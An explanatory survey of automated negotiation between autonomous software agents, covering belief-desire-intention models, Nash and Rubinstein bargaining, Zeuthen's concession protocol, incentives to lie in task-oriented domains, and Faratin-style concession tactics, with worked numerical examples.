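# Negotiation and argumentation between autonomous agents, and the models of mental state they use

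## Why autonomous agents have to negotiate

Automated negotiation is the study of how computer programs with different goals can reach agreements. It belongs to artificial intelligence and borrows from economics and social psychology. The programs are agents, meaning that each decides for itself how to pursue its goals. *Argumentation-based negotiation* (Rahwan, Ramchurn and colleagues, 2004) notes that engineers have used agents in electronic trading, business process management, air traffic control and spacecraft control. Some negotiating agents exchange only offers. Others also exchange arguments, which may be reasons, threats or promises, to justify their own position or change the other side's.

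*Reaching agreements through argumentation* (Kraus, Sycara and Evenchik, 1998) uses robots on Mars to illustrate the problem. One robot has a powerful camera, and another has a hand nimble enough to pick chunks of mineral out of the surrounding debris. Each wants samples of a different mineral, and neither gains anything from the other's success. The hand robot has to dig in a dimly lit area, so it asks the camera robot for a scan, which would help it a great deal. The camera robot refuses because scanning would take time from its own digging. The hand robot then offers to sort the camera robot's samples in exchange for the scan. This would leave the camera robot with a lighter load containing more mineral, a benefit it can weigh against the lost time.

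The hand robot cannot simply order the scan. An ordinary subroutine runs whenever another part of the program calls it, but *Automated Negotiation* (Jennings, Faratin and colleagues, 2001) adopts a definition in which an agent controls both its internal state and its own behaviour, so a message from another agent can never be more than a request. Anyone who wants something from an agent has to convince it, usually through proposals, trades and concessions. A central scheduler with authority over both robots would remove the difficulty, but Kraus and colleagues have in mind settings without one.

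Jennings and colleagues add that even cooperative agents need to negotiate. The logic that Kraus and colleagues built helps to explain why. In that logic, a group of agents is cooperative at a given moment if its members share at least one goal and it is common belief among them that they do. They can still hold other goals that contradict each other, and they may become adversaries once the shared goal lapses. For example, two robots from the same space agency could both want the mission to succeed and both want the only charging point.

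### Beliefs, desires, goals and intentions

Much of the literature describes an agent's inner workings in terms from human psychology. In a program, these terms name parts of the stored state, which may be as simple as a variable or a database. Rao and Georgeff explain why a program might need such parts in *BDI Agents* (1995), using the example of an air traffic management system then on trial at Sydney airport.

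The system gets wind readings only from some aircraft, at some places and times, so it has to keep a picture of the world and update it as readings come in. That picture is its beliefs. Its desires are its objectives, such as landing one flight at 19:00, landing another at 19:01, and landing as many aircraft as possible. It may be unable to achieve all of these together. It also needs intentions, because it would spend its time computing while the situation changed if it replanned after every gust, and would eventually fail if it never replanned. It therefore stores its chosen plan as its intentions, follows that plan by default, and reconsiders when something important changes.

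Kraus and colleagues put a further layer, goals, between desires and intentions. A robot may desire both to dig and to save its battery. At any given time, it selects a consistent subset of its desires as its goals. It then plans how to achieve these goals, and the planning produces its intentions. In their logic, an agent adopts every goal as an intention, but some intentions are not goals. For example, an agent may intend an action only because another agent has threatened it or promised it a reward.

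They also require that intentions be consistent, so an agent cannot intend two things if doing one rules out the other. The camera robot refuses because it already intends to dig during a certain hour and so cannot also intend to scan then. The hand robot has to get it to drop the first intention before it can adopt the second. An agent's beliefs, however, may contradict each other without the agent noticing, and it may be wrong about what other agents believe or want.

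Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, draw another distinction, between an intention-to and an intention-that, which explains when an agent needs help. An agent can hold an intention-to only toward its own action, and only if it believes it can carry that action out. The intention commits it to working out how to act and, eventually, to acting. An intention-that concerns a state of affairs. Both rule out conflicting intentions, but an intention-that does not directly commit the agent to any action. In their example, Kate and Dan cook dinner together. Dan has an intention-to make the lasagna and an intention-that Kate be able to make the appetizer. He will not make the appetizer himself, but he should avoid using the pan she needs.

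Kraus and colleagues apply the distinction between intention-to and intention-that to agents that have not agreed to a shared activity. Here an intention-that covers whatever an agent wants to bring about but must rely on others for. The hand robot has an intention-to dig, which it can carry out alone. It also has an intention-that the dark area be scanned, and it must negotiate to get the camera robot to adopt an intention-to scan it. Sometimes the other agent only needs to give up an intention that stands in the way.

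### The agreement space

Jennings and colleagues describe negotiation as a search through an agreement space, the set of all deals that agents could propose, with one dimension for each issue under discussion. Each agent finds only part of the space acceptable. The agents propose points or whole regions in it until enough of them accept one or the rules end the search.

Any such search has three components in their account:

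- The protocol is the set of rules on who may send which message, and when. It also fixes who may take part and what closes the negotiation.
- The object of negotiation is the range of issues to settle. It may be a price alone or hundreds of terms. In some negotiations the terms are fixed and the only choice is to take them or leave them, in others the agents may change the values, and in the freest they may add or remove issues, as when a car dealer throws in a year's insurance to close a sale.
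- The decision model is whatever an agent uses to choose its moves within the protocol.

How much an agent's decision model matters depends on the protocol. In an ascending auction, a bidder that knows what the item is worth to it can do no better than stay in until the price reaches that value, so more elaborate reasoning helps little. If the protocol leaves agents free to choose their moves, the agent with the better model gets the better deal.

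A small example with two issues, price and delivery date, makes the picture exact. Suppose a buyer's agent wants a spare part from a supplier's agent. Write $p$ for the price in euros and $d$ for the delivery time in days, with one day the fastest possible. Utility is a number that measures how good a deal is for an agent. Let the part be worth 100 euros to the buyer, less two euros for every day of waiting. Let the supplier's costs be 70 euros, less one euro for every day it may take. Then

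$$u_{buyer} = 100 - p - 2d, \qquad u_{supplier} = p + d - 70.$$

An agent refuses any offer that would leave it with less than its reservation value, which is the utility it gets without a deal. If both reservation values are zero, the buyer accepts any price up to $100 - 2d$ euros for delivery in $d$ days, and the supplier accepts any price from $70 - d$ euros upward. For delivery in five days, any price from 65 to 90 euros suits both. This range narrows as delivery gets slower. At 30 days only a price of 40 euros suits both, and beyond 30 days no price does.

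Now suppose another customer would bring the supplier a profit of 30 euros on the same part. The supplier's reservation value rises to 30. For delivery in one day it now wants at least 99 euros, while the buyer will still pay no more than 98, and with slower delivery the gap grows. The two regions no longer touch, so however well the agents bargain, they can reach a deal only if one of the regions moves. Jennings and colleagues allow a region to grow, shrink or shift during the negotiation, either because circumstances change or because one agent persuades another to see things differently.

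A deal in the overlap can still be a poor one. In the earlier case where both reservation values are zero, a deal at 80 euros and five days gives the buyer a utility of 10 and the supplier 15. A deal at 85 euros and one day would give the buyer 13 and the supplier 16, so both would be better off. A deal is Pareto-efficient if no other deal would improve it for one side without making the other worse off. Here every deal with one-day delivery is Pareto-efficient, since from there only the price can change, and each euro gained by one side is lost by the other. A Pareto-efficient deal can still be unfair. At 98 euros and one day, the deal is efficient, but the supplier takes the whole gain and the buyer is no better off than with no deal.

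Anyone who can see both formulas can work this out quickly, but each agent usually knows only its own utility and has to guess at the other's. If the buyer can answer only yes or no, the supplier learns very little from a refusal and has to pick another offer more or less blindly. If the buyer replies that the price is fine but the delivery date is too late, the supplier knows which way to move. A counter-offer also helps, although the supplier then has to infer the buyer's reasons from the terms.

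### Negotiation, persuasion and deliberation

Agents also talk to each other for other purposes. These are usually classified using a scheme for human dialogues that the argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe published in 1995. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney summarise its six types in *Computational Representation of Persuasive Argument*. Three of them are closely related to agreements about action. In a negotiation, parties with conflicting interests need each other's cooperation, and each tries to get the best deal for itself. In a persuasion dialogue, one party tries to get another to endorse a statement, which may be a belief or a proposal for action. In a deliberation, the parties share responsibility for deciding what to do. The other three types are inquiry, where nobody yet knows the answer to a question; information-seeking, where one party thinks the other knows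 it; and the quarrel, which Walton and Krabbe call eristic dialogue.

Arguments made during a negotiation often cross into persuasion. Prakken's *Models of Persuasion Dialogue* distinguishes the two by the conflict they aim to resolve, which is a difference of opinion in persuasion and a conflict of interest in negotiation. Walton's *Commitment, Types of Dialogue & Fallacies* (1992) distinguishes them by what the speakers commit themselves to. A negotiator commits to a concession of goods or services, made to encourage a concession in return, and does not thereby assert that anything is true. If the hand robot shows that the scan will take five minutes rather than an hour, and the camera robot agrees for that reason alone, the hand robot has persuaded it. They have negotiated if the camera robot agrees in return for getting its samples sorted.

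Atkinson and colleagues tabulate every combination of positions that two parties can start from. When one party wants a single action done and the other does not, the tables list persuasion and continued disagreement, but not negotiation. Negotiation becomes an option when there are two actions and one party wants both done while the other wants neither, probably because they can then compromise on one action being done and the other not.

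Real conversations mix the types of dialogue. McBurney and Parsons (2009), in *Dialogue Games for Agent Argumentation*, describe a purchase in which the buyer asks for information, the seller tries to convince the buyer that some feature matters, and then the two bargain. They also object to speaking of a dialogue's goal, because only participants have goals. An agent may enter a negotiation to delay or block a deal, gather information, or signal something to a third party. For anyone designing an agent, another agent's decision to negotiate is therefore weak evidence that it wants to agree.

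Authors also differ over how broadly to define "negotiation". Jennings and colleagues define it as the process by which a group of agents reaches a mutually acceptable agreement on some matter, which also covers successful deliberation. Walton and Krabbe limit it to the division of a scarce resource. Tang, Norman and Parsons, in *Agent-based Dialogues to Support Plan Execution by Human Teams*, consider this limit arguably too narrow. Rahwan and colleagues try to reconcile the two definitions. They keep the scarce resources and the accompanying conflict of interest, but count as a resource anything an agent needs to achieve something, including services and time. This broad view of resources makes the practical difference between the definitions small. An hour of the camera robot's time is a scarce resource, for example, so the Mars robots are negotiating under either definition.

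Researchers build negotiating agents in three main ways. Game-theoretic methods treat the encounter as a game and look for strategies and protocols that have good properties when each player does the best it can for itself. Heuristic methods use rules of thumb to find a good deal, rather than the best possible one, with a reasonable amount of computation. Argumentation-based methods let agents send arguments along with their offers to change what the other side will accept. Kraus and colleagues hold that an agent can do this effectively only if it can reason about the other's beliefs, desires, goals and intentions.

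## Reaching agreement by exchanging offers

In the spare-part example, any price from 69 to 98 euros for next-day delivery gives a Pareto-efficient deal, so the agents need some other way to choose. Before computers could negotiate, economists tried to predict which deal two rational parties would reach. Designers of agents later turned the economists' answers into protocols and strategies.

### The Nash bargaining solution

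Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked how much two people should expect to gain from a chance to cooperate. He left out the haggling and looked for conditions that any reasonable outcome should meet. Textbooks usually list four:

- Pareto efficiency: the parties settle on a Pareto-efficient deal.
- Symmetry: if the two sides are in identical positions, they gain equally.
- Scale invariance: the units and zero point of each side's utility make no difference. An agent gets no advantage from counting in cents when the other counts in euros.
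- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some deals drop out and the one the parties would have chosen is still there, they still choose it.

Nash proved that only one outcome meets all of these conditions. Write $u_1$ and $u_2$ for the two utilities and $d_1$ and $d_2$ for the reservation values. The solution is the deal that maximises the product of the gains,

$$(u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2),$$

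among deals that leave neither side below its reservation value.

Nash's proof assumes that the parties can agree on lotteries between deals, so any average of two available outcomes is also available. The utilities can be rescaled so that the deal with the largest product of gains gives each side a gain of 1. No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between that deal and the (1, 1) deal would have a product above 1. All the available deals therefore fit inside a larger, symmetric region with (1, 1) on its edge. In that region, symmetry and efficiency together require the solution to be (1, 1). Removing the extra deals doesn't change the solution, by independence of irrelevant alternatives.

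For the spare part, the two gains add up to 29 euros with next-day delivery. The product of the gains is largest when each side gets half, at a price of 83.50 euros. Nash's own example is a barter between Bill and Jack, who have no money. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60. If Bill also gave up a box, the gains would be 8 and 6, which look more equal, but the product would fall to 48.

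An agent with a better fallback gets a better deal. Suppose agents A and B have to divide 10 hours on a machine, and each values an hour at one unit of utility. Without a deal, A has 2 units, perhaps from an older machine, and B has nothing. If A gets $x$ hours and B gets $10 - x$, the product of their gains is $(x - 2)(10 - x)$, which is largest at $x = 6$. A then gets 6 hours and B gets 4, so each has 4 units more than without a deal.

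The most disputed condition is independence of irrelevant alternatives. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of axioms leads to a different unique solution, which gives each side a gain in proportion to its largest possible gain. Suppose A has no use for more than 7 of the machine-hours. Its largest possible gain is then 5, while B's is still 8. The Nash solution still gives A 6 hours, because the deals that were ruled out would not have been chosen anyway. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution gives A only about 5.1 hours. Two agents with perfect knowledge of each other could therefore still disagree if their designers had adopted different standards.

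To compute the Nash deal, an agent has to know the other side's reservation value and its utility for every possible deal. Nash assumed that each party has full knowledge of the other's tastes and preferences. The agent does not need to know what the other side believes or intends, or why it values what it does.

### Taking turns

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) models the exchange of offers explicitly. Two players divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or refuses and makes the next proposal. They can go on forever, but both players lose by delaying. In the best-known version, each round of delay multiplies the value of player 1's share by a discount factor $\delta_1$ and of player 2's by $\delta_2$, both between 0 and 1. A more patient player has a higher discount factor.

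Let $x$ be the share player 1 keeps when it proposes, and $y$ the share player 2 keeps when it proposes. Player 2 can refuse and get $y$ one round later, which is worth $\delta_2 y$ now. Player 1 therefore offers exactly that much and keeps the rest. Player 2 reasons the same way on its own turn, so

$$1 - x = \delta_2\, y, \qquad 1 - y = \delta_1\, x,$$

and solving for $x$ gives

$$x = \frac{1 - \delta_2}{1 - \delta_1 \delta_2}.$$

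This is the only perfect equilibrium, an outcome in which each player's plan is its best reply at every stage, even after a refusal. That requirement rules out threats that a player would have no reason to carry out.

Suppose the buyer of the spare part makes the first offer, and the two agents are dividing the 29 euros of joint gain. If both discount factors are 0.9, the buyer keeps about 53 per cent of the gain and pays about 82.74 euros. If the supplier is less patient, with a discount factor of 0.8, the buyer keeps about 71 per cent and pays about 77.29 euros. The supplier then receives over five euros less, although its production costs have not changed.

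The agreement also depends on how delay reduces the players' payoffs. Rubinstein also considered players who each lose a fixed amount for every round of delay. If player 1 loses less per round than player 2, player 1 gets the whole pie, however small the difference.

With equal discount factors the first proposer's share is $1/(1+\delta)$, which approaches one half as the rounds get shorter. An even split is also the Nash deal for the spare part. Nash had looked for this kind of link, and in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950) he derived his solution both from axioms and from a model of the players' moves.

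The players in Rubinstein's model must know each other's preferences and patience, and each must know that the other knows, because every offer depends on what the other player expects to get next. Under those conditions, the first player offers the equilibrium split and the other accepts it at once, so a long exchange of offers is a sign that a player lacks information.

### Conceding step by step

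In 1930, the economist Frederik Zeuthen suggested another way to model the exchange. *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1989) built it into a protocol for programs, now known as the monotonic concession protocol. In each round, both agents propose a deal at the same time. After the first round, each agent must either repeat its last proposal or concede by proposing a deal that gives the other agent more. The agents agree when one offers the other at least as much as the other is asking for. If both repeat their proposals in the same round, the negotiation ends in conflict and each agent is left with its reservation value. If the number of possible deals is finite, the negotiation must end.

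The protocol leaves open who should concede. Zeuthen's answer was the agent with more to lose from a breakdown. Let $g_A$ be A's gain over its reservation value, $x_A$ the deal A proposes and $x_B$ the deal B proposes. A's willingness to risk conflict is

$$\mathrm{Risk}_A = \frac{g_A(x_A) - g_A(x_B)}{g_A(x_A)}.$$

Agent A's risk value is what it would lose by accepting B's offer, divided by what it would lose if the talks failed. A does better on average by standing firm as long as the probability that B will stand firm is below this value. The agent with the lower risk value concedes just enough that the other must concede next. If the values are equal, both agents concede.

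Suppose that A proposes 9 of the 10 machine-hours for itself, and B proposes that A get 4. A's gain would be 7 under its own proposal and 2 under B's. B's would be 6 under its own proposal and 1 under A's. The risks are

$$\mathrm{Risk}_A = \frac{7-2}{7} = \frac{5}{7} \approx 0.71, \qquad \mathrm{Risk}_B = \frac{6-1}{6} = \frac{5}{6} \approx 0.83,$$

so A has to concede. If the agents deal in whole hours, A drops its demand to 8. Both risks are now two thirds and both agents have to give way, A by asking for 7 hours and B by offering 5. The risks are equal again, at two fifths. Both give way once more and meet at 6 hours, the Nash deal.

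That is no accident. As Endriss (2006), in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*, explains, a little algebra turns the comparison of risks into a comparison of products:

$$\mathrm{Risk}_A \le \mathrm{Risk}_B \iff g_A(x_A)\,g_B(x_A) \le g_A(x_B)\,g_B(x_B).$$

The agent whose own proposal has the lower product of gains has to concede. In the example, A's opening proposal has a product of 7 and B's has 12, so A concedes first. A concession obliges the other agent to concede in turn only if it raises the conceding agent's product to at least the other's. The proposals therefore move towards the deal with the highest product. An agent proposing that deal never has to concede while the other's proposal has a lower product. *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games* (Harsanyi, 1956) discusses Zeuthen's theory alongside Nash's. Harsanyi also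 proved that Zeuthen's rule leads to Nash's solution.

The Zeuthen strategy is not in equilibrium with itself, because an agent can gain by departing from it in the last round when the other does not. Zlotkin and Rosenschein give the example of two agents who each have a letter for the same address. One of them may as well carry both letters, and each first proposes that the other should go. Their risks are equal, so under Zeuthen's rule both concede and a coin toss decides who goes. But an agent that expects the other to concede does better by not conceding, because the other will then certainly carry both letters. Zlotkin and Rosenschein fix this by having both agents choose at random in the last round whether to concede. With this change, sometimes neither concedes and they lose a deal that both wanted.

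Endriss describes a simpler protocol that avoids the problem. Each agent makes one proposal, and the proposal with the higher product wins. An agent can then do no better than to propose the product-maximising deal that suits it best.

Agents need as much knowledge to use these protocols as to apply Nash's formula. A cannot calculate B's risk without knowing how much B would gain from each proposal. A cannot even be sure it is following the rules, because its new proposal counts as a concession only if B prefers it to A's previous one.

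### Tasks, goals and lies

Zlotkin and Rosenschein went on to study what happens when agents have to ask each other what they want. The outcome depends on the setting, and *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) distinguishes three types of setting, each more general than the one before.

In a task-oriented domain, every agent has a list of jobs that it could do alone, and the agents can save effort by exchanging jobs. An agent's utility from a deal is the effort its original list requires minus the effort its new one requires. In a state-oriented domain, agents want to bring the world into a certain state, and one agent's actions can help or hinder another's. Their goals may be incompatible, for example if one wants the orange block on top of the blue one and the other wants the reverse. In a worth-oriented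 domain, an agent gives every state a score, so it can settle for a state that falls short of its ideal, which makes compromise easier.

The standard task-oriented example has two postmen, who may exchange letters before delivering them and must then return to the post office. Each wants only to walk as short a distance as possible. Both know the map, but neither knows which letters the other has. They could begin by declaring their letters and then negotiate as if the declarations were true, but this would give each of them a reason to lie.

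Suppose the streets form a loop 8 units long. B has a letter for the far side, and A has one letter for a house next to the post office and another for a house just short of the far side. Working alone, each would have to walk 8 units. If both are honest, they toss a coin and the loser delivers everything, which saves each of them 4 units on average.

Now suppose A hides the letter for the nearby house. A's declared round is only 6 units long, so B cannot expect A to agree to walk the whole loop. The only deal left is for B to take both declared letters, which it can deliver on its way round without walking any extra distance. A then delivers the hidden letter undetected, walking 2 units and saving 6.

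Zlotkin and Rosenschein also describe phantom letters, which do not exist. A postman who claims to have one for a distant house can expect to get the part of the round in that direction, and can then turn back early. In one of their examples, this raises the liar's average saving from 3 units to 4. A decoy is a phantom that the agent can produce on demand, for example by writing a note and putting it in an envelope.

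Lotteries remove some of these temptations. In an all-or-nothing deal, a weighted coin decides which agent does all the jobs. If A hides its nearby letter under this rule, the agents agree on a 3/8 chance that A walks the whole loop, and otherwise A walks 2 units. A's average distance is 4.25 units, so it saves 3.75, which is less than the 4 it would have saved by telling the truth. Inventing a phantom letter also becomes risky, because the other agent may be chosen to deliver it and ask for the letter. If the penalty for being caught is heavy enough, an agent no longer gains by lying about a phantom letter.

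How far this works depends on how the costs of jobs combine. A domain is subadditive if doing two lists of jobs together never costs more than doing them separately, as with the postmen. It is concave if extra jobs never add more cost to a long list than to a shorter list contained in it. Zlotkin and Rosenschein show that this holds for agents that share database queries. A domain is modular if the cost of two combined lists is the sum of their costs minus the cost of the overlap, as with agents sending faxes, where the cost is one connection per destination. The table shows which lies can benefit an agent in each type of domain when the protocol leads to the deal with the highest product.

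| Deals allowed | Subadditive | Concave | Modular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed division of jobs | Hiding, phantom, decoy | Hiding, phantom, decoy | Hiding |
| All-or-nothing lottery | Decoy; phantom if there is no penalty | None | None |
| Any lottery over divisions | Hiding, decoy; phantom if there is no penalty | Hiding | Hiding |

In a concave domain, agents gain nothing from lying if the protocol uses all-or-nothing deals, so neither agent needs an opponent model to work out what the other is hiding.

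Lies are harder to prevent in state-oriented and worth-oriented domains. An agent can misreport its goal, or how much each outcome is worth to it. In the machine-hours example, suppose A claims that it would have 4 units without a deal, when it would really have 2. If B believes it, the agents maximise $(x - 4)(10 - x)$, and A gets 7 hours, one more than if it had told the truth.

### What private information costs

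In that example the lie only moves an hour from one side to the other. When both sides can exaggerate, they may also fail to reach a deal. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that in a large class of cases no protocol can prevent this.

Their theorem concerns a seller with one item and a single possible buyer. The seller knows what the item is worth to it, and the buyer knows what it is worth to the buyer. Each knows only the range and probabilities of the other's value. The two values are independent of each other, and every value within its range is possible. The ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure beforehand that a sale makes sense. Both sides are neutral towards risk. Under these conditions, no protocol has an equilibrium with all of the following properties:

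- the item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and only then;
- neither side, knowing its own value, expects to lose by taking part;
- the agents need no money from outside.

The theorem covers every possible protocol because of the revelation principle, a result in game theory. If a protocol achieves an outcome in equilibrium, so can one that asks the agents directly for their private information and gives them reason to report it truthfully. Myerson and Satterthwaite therefore only had to examine protocols of this second kind.

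The difficulty is funding the payments that keep both agents honest. Suppose the buyer pays the cost the seller states, and the seller receives the value the buyer states. Neither can improve its own price by lying, so both may as well tell the truth. But in every worthwhile sale the seller receives more than the buyer pays, so a third party has to make up the difference. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no cleverer payment rule eliminates this shortfall.

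Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100 euros. In the best protocol available, the agents trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25 euros. About 44 per cent of worthwhile sales do not happen, but these are the least valuable ones, so the agents lose about 16 per cent of the total possible gain.

A simple rule reaches this limit. Both agents name a price simultaneously, and if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, a buyer who values the item at 60 euros bids about 48, and a seller who values it at 40 asks for about 52. They don't trade, although a price of 50 would have left each of them 10 euros better off.

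The theorem does not apply if everyone knows that the buyer's value is above 60 euros and the seller's is below 50, because a fixed price of 55 then always works. It also does not cover the postmen, who know from the start that some deal will leave neither of them worse off. Where the theorem does apply, a better opponent model may reduce the loss if the agent can learn something about the other side before they start. But as long as real uncertainty remains on both sides, some good deals will fail, even between agents that reason perfectly.

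### Fixed preferences and unlimited computation

These methods assume that agents know what they want and that their wants don't change. In their 1996 article, Zlotkin and Rosenschein explicitly assume that goals stay fixed during the negotiation, and contrast this with Katia Sycara's work on agents that change each other's goals. Jennings and colleagues add that people find it very hard to state consistent preferences. Someone buying a particular CD can tell an agent to find the lowest price, but few people could assign a number to every combination of price, quality, delivery date and penalty clause.

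Game theory partly addresses the problem of not knowing what another agent wants. In a game of incomplete information, which Harsanyi developed in the 1960s, each player has a type that covers everything it privately knows, including its own preferences. The other players assign probabilities to its possible types and revise them as they watch it act. An agent can therefore manage without knowing the other's preferences if it knows which ones are possible and how likely each is.

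Offers and delays can work as signals when agents have different information. A buyer who badly needs a part loses more from a week without it than one who is only mildly interested, so willingness to wait is some evidence that a buyer places a low value on the part. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, in *Bargaining with incomplete information*, treat differences in information as an appealing explanation for why people have trouble reaching agreements that would benefit both sides. On this view, the parties may have to go through a strike or a long stalemate to prove a claim that they could not prove by talking.

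Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it has no direct effect on payoffs and nobody can check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that such messages can still carry information if the two sides' interests overlap enough. In 1989 Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons applied the idea to bargaining. A buyer who claims not to be keen may get a better price, but risks ending the talks. Buyers with a lot to gain from a deal avoid that risk, so the seller can infer that a buyer who makes the claim probably has less to gain.

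Game theory can represent some changes of mind. If the camera robot on Mars learns that a scan is quicker than it thought, it may rank the deals differently without changing its ultimate goals, and game theorists can describe this as an update about the facts. The theory deals much less well with an agent that has never considered an option or that adopts a new goal. Those cases are much of the argument for letting agents exchange reasons.

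The objection about computation is harder to answer. Jennings and colleagues point out that the number of strategies and interactions to consider grows exponentially. Even the Zeuthen strategy can require an exponential number of utility calculations in each round. They compare the problem to chess, which has a solution that nobody can compute. Incomplete information requires still more computation, because an agent has to reason about every type the other agent might be and what each type would infer from its offers.

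Such models also tend to have many equilibria, which leaves a designer unsure which behaviour to program. *Bargaining With Two-Sided Incomplete Information* presents an exception, in which two agents, each unsure about the other, alternate offers with no time limit. The equilibrium is unique in all but special cases.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein reply that designers can work out the strategy in advance. They imagine companies meeting to choose a protocol whose best strategy is simple and public, so that an agent only has to carry it out. They also think game theory suits programs better than people, because a program can have an explicit utility function and follow a fixed strategy. Both arguments are strong when the domain is narrow and the companies can agree on the rules. But even then, a postman agent has to find the shortest round for each set of letters it considers, and no known method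 does that quickly for every large map. When the rules leave agents more freedom, or there are too many deals to search, designers have mostly turned to concession formulas and to methods that learn the other side's preferences from its offers.

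## Concession tactics and learning what the other side wants

An agent can bargain without working out an equilibrium if it has a rule for choosing its next offer. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, devised several such rules while working on a British Telecom process for quoting customers the cost of a new network. In their scenario, the customer service department's agent needs one of several outside agents to check the customer's credit, and they negotiate over the price, the quality, the completion time and the penalty for breaking the contract. The customer service agent cannot compute the Nash deal because it does not know the credit checkers' utilities, constraints or methods, or even whether a deal is possible.

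Faratin and colleagues call their rules tactics. Each tactic turns something the agent can observe, such as the time left or the other side's last few offers, into a value for one issue.

### Conceding as time runs out

Suppose a buyer would like to pay 100 euros and will pay at most 200. A time-dependent tactic moves its offer from one end of this range to the other as the deadline approaches. The share of the range that the buyer has conceded by time $t$ is

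$$\alpha(t) = k + (1-k)\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $T$ is the deadline, $k$ is the share it concedes in its opening offer, and $\beta$ controls the shape of the curve. The buyer offers $100 + 100\,\alpha(t)$ euros. A seller uses the same formula to come down from its highest price. With $k = 0$, the buyer's offers in euros are:

| Time used | β = 0.2 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
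| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 25% | 100 | 125 | 176 |
| 50% | 103 | 150 | 187 |
| 75% | 124 | 175 | 194 |
| 90% | 159 | 190 | 198 |
| All | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Negotiation researchers call the stubborn pattern ($\beta$ below 1) Boulware, after a General Electric executive known for making a single firm offer in wage talks. An agent with $\beta$ above 1 is a conceder.

The agent uses the same calculation to decide when to accept. It accepts the other side's offer if that offer is at least as good for it as the one it is about to send. A buyer with $\beta = 1$ therefore refuses a price of 140 euros a quarter of the way through, when its own next offer would be 125. If the seller still wants 140 halfway through, the buyer accepts, because it would otherwise offer 150.

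If two agents both use time-dependent tactics, share a deadline and have overlapping price ranges, they are certain to agree. Sierra, Faratin and Jennings prove this in *A Service-Oriented Negotiation Model between Autonomous Agents* by noting that each agent offers its reservation value at the deadline if it has not settled earlier. Agreement is no longer guaranteed if the deadlines differ, because a Boulware agent may still be holding out when the other one leaves.

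### Scarcity and imitation

Time is only one source of pressure. A buyer with several suppliers to choose from can afford to be firm with each of them, and a resource-dependent tactic builds this into the formula. In one version, Faratin and colleagues replace the time term with

$$\alpha(t) = k + (1-k)\,e^{-r(t)},$$

where $r(t)$ is the amount of the resource that remains. If the resource is the number of suppliers still negotiating and $k = 0$, our buyer offers about 105 euros when there are three suppliers and 137 when only one is left.

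Another version keeps the time-dependent formula but varies the deadline. The agent calculates the time remaining by multiplying the time it thinks reasonable for negotiating with one supplier by the number of suppliers, then dividing by the average number of messages exchanged with each so far. If the reasonable time is 10 minutes and each conversation has reached five messages, the agent gives itself another eight minutes when there are four suppliers and another two minutes when there is one.

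An imitative tactic copies the other side's concessions, which protects an agent from giving away much more than it gets. If a seller drops its price from 250 to 225 euros, a buyer that has offered 120 can raise its offer by the same 25 euros, to 145. Alternatively, it can copy the change proportionally, multiplying its offer by 250/225 to get about 133. Other variants average the seller's behaviour over several rounds, or add a small random amount so that the agents do not get stuck. In every variant, the agent keeps its offers within its own acceptable range.

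Proportional imitation keeps the product of the two prices constant. In the example the product is 30,000, so the two sides would meet at about 173 euros if the seller came down that far. Sierra and colleagues use this to work out whether an agent with a time-dependent tactic will reach a deal with an imitator. Two imitators may never agree, since each can wait for the other to move.

Agents can also combine tactics. Suppose a seller's time-dependent tactic produces a price of 240 euros and its imitative tactic produces 225. If the seller gives the first three times the weight of the second, it asks for 236.25. Faratin and colleagues use the word "strategy" for a way of changing these weights during the negotiation, for example by giving imitation less weight as the deadline gets closer.

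### Which tactics do well

Faratin and colleagues ran simulations because nobody could predict from the formulas alone which tactics would succeed. A buyer and a seller bargained over price, with randomly chosen price ranges that always overlapped. The researchers tested nine groups of tactics, three from each family, against each other in 200 random settings per experiment.

Boulware agents were expected to do best when there was plenty of time. They did get good prices when they reached a deal, but they reached far fewer deals than the others, and agents that conceded at a steady rate did better overall. On average, steady conceders also did slightly better than they would have if both sides had revealed their reservation prices and split the difference.

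With short deadlines, most tactics produced fewer deals, and fast conceders overtook Boulware agents, though steady concession still did best. Imitators ranked around third or fourth under both short and long deadlines. Agents that judged the pressure by the number of messages exchanged, rather than by time, did badly when deadlines were short.

Faratin and colleagues also charged the agents for each message. Boulware agents had earned more than fast conceders in the long negotiations, but they sent so many messages that they did worse once the charge was deducted. A seller that opened with an offer near the top of its range generally earned more than one that opened near the bottom, but its negotiations took longer.

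These rankings depend on which other agents take part. The Boulware agents in the main experiments were extremely stubborn, with $\beta$ no higher than 0.2, and milder versions did better. Proportional imitation also distorted the first set of results in favour of buyers, because the same percentage concession is a larger sum for the seller, who names the higher price. The simulations still show that an agent can negotiate reasonably well over a price without an explicit model of the other side's preferences, let alone its beliefs or goals.

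Agents built on such rules need extensive testing, as Jennings and colleagues point out, because their designers cannot usually predict how they will behave.

### Trading one issue for another

When a deal covers two or more issues, an agent may be able to improve an offer for the other side without making it worse for itself. Tactics that treat each issue separately miss these opportunities. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (2002), in *Using similarity criteria to make issue trade-offs in automated negotiations*, therefore propose that the agent look at all the offers worth as much to it as its own last one, and pick the one most similar to the other side's last offer.

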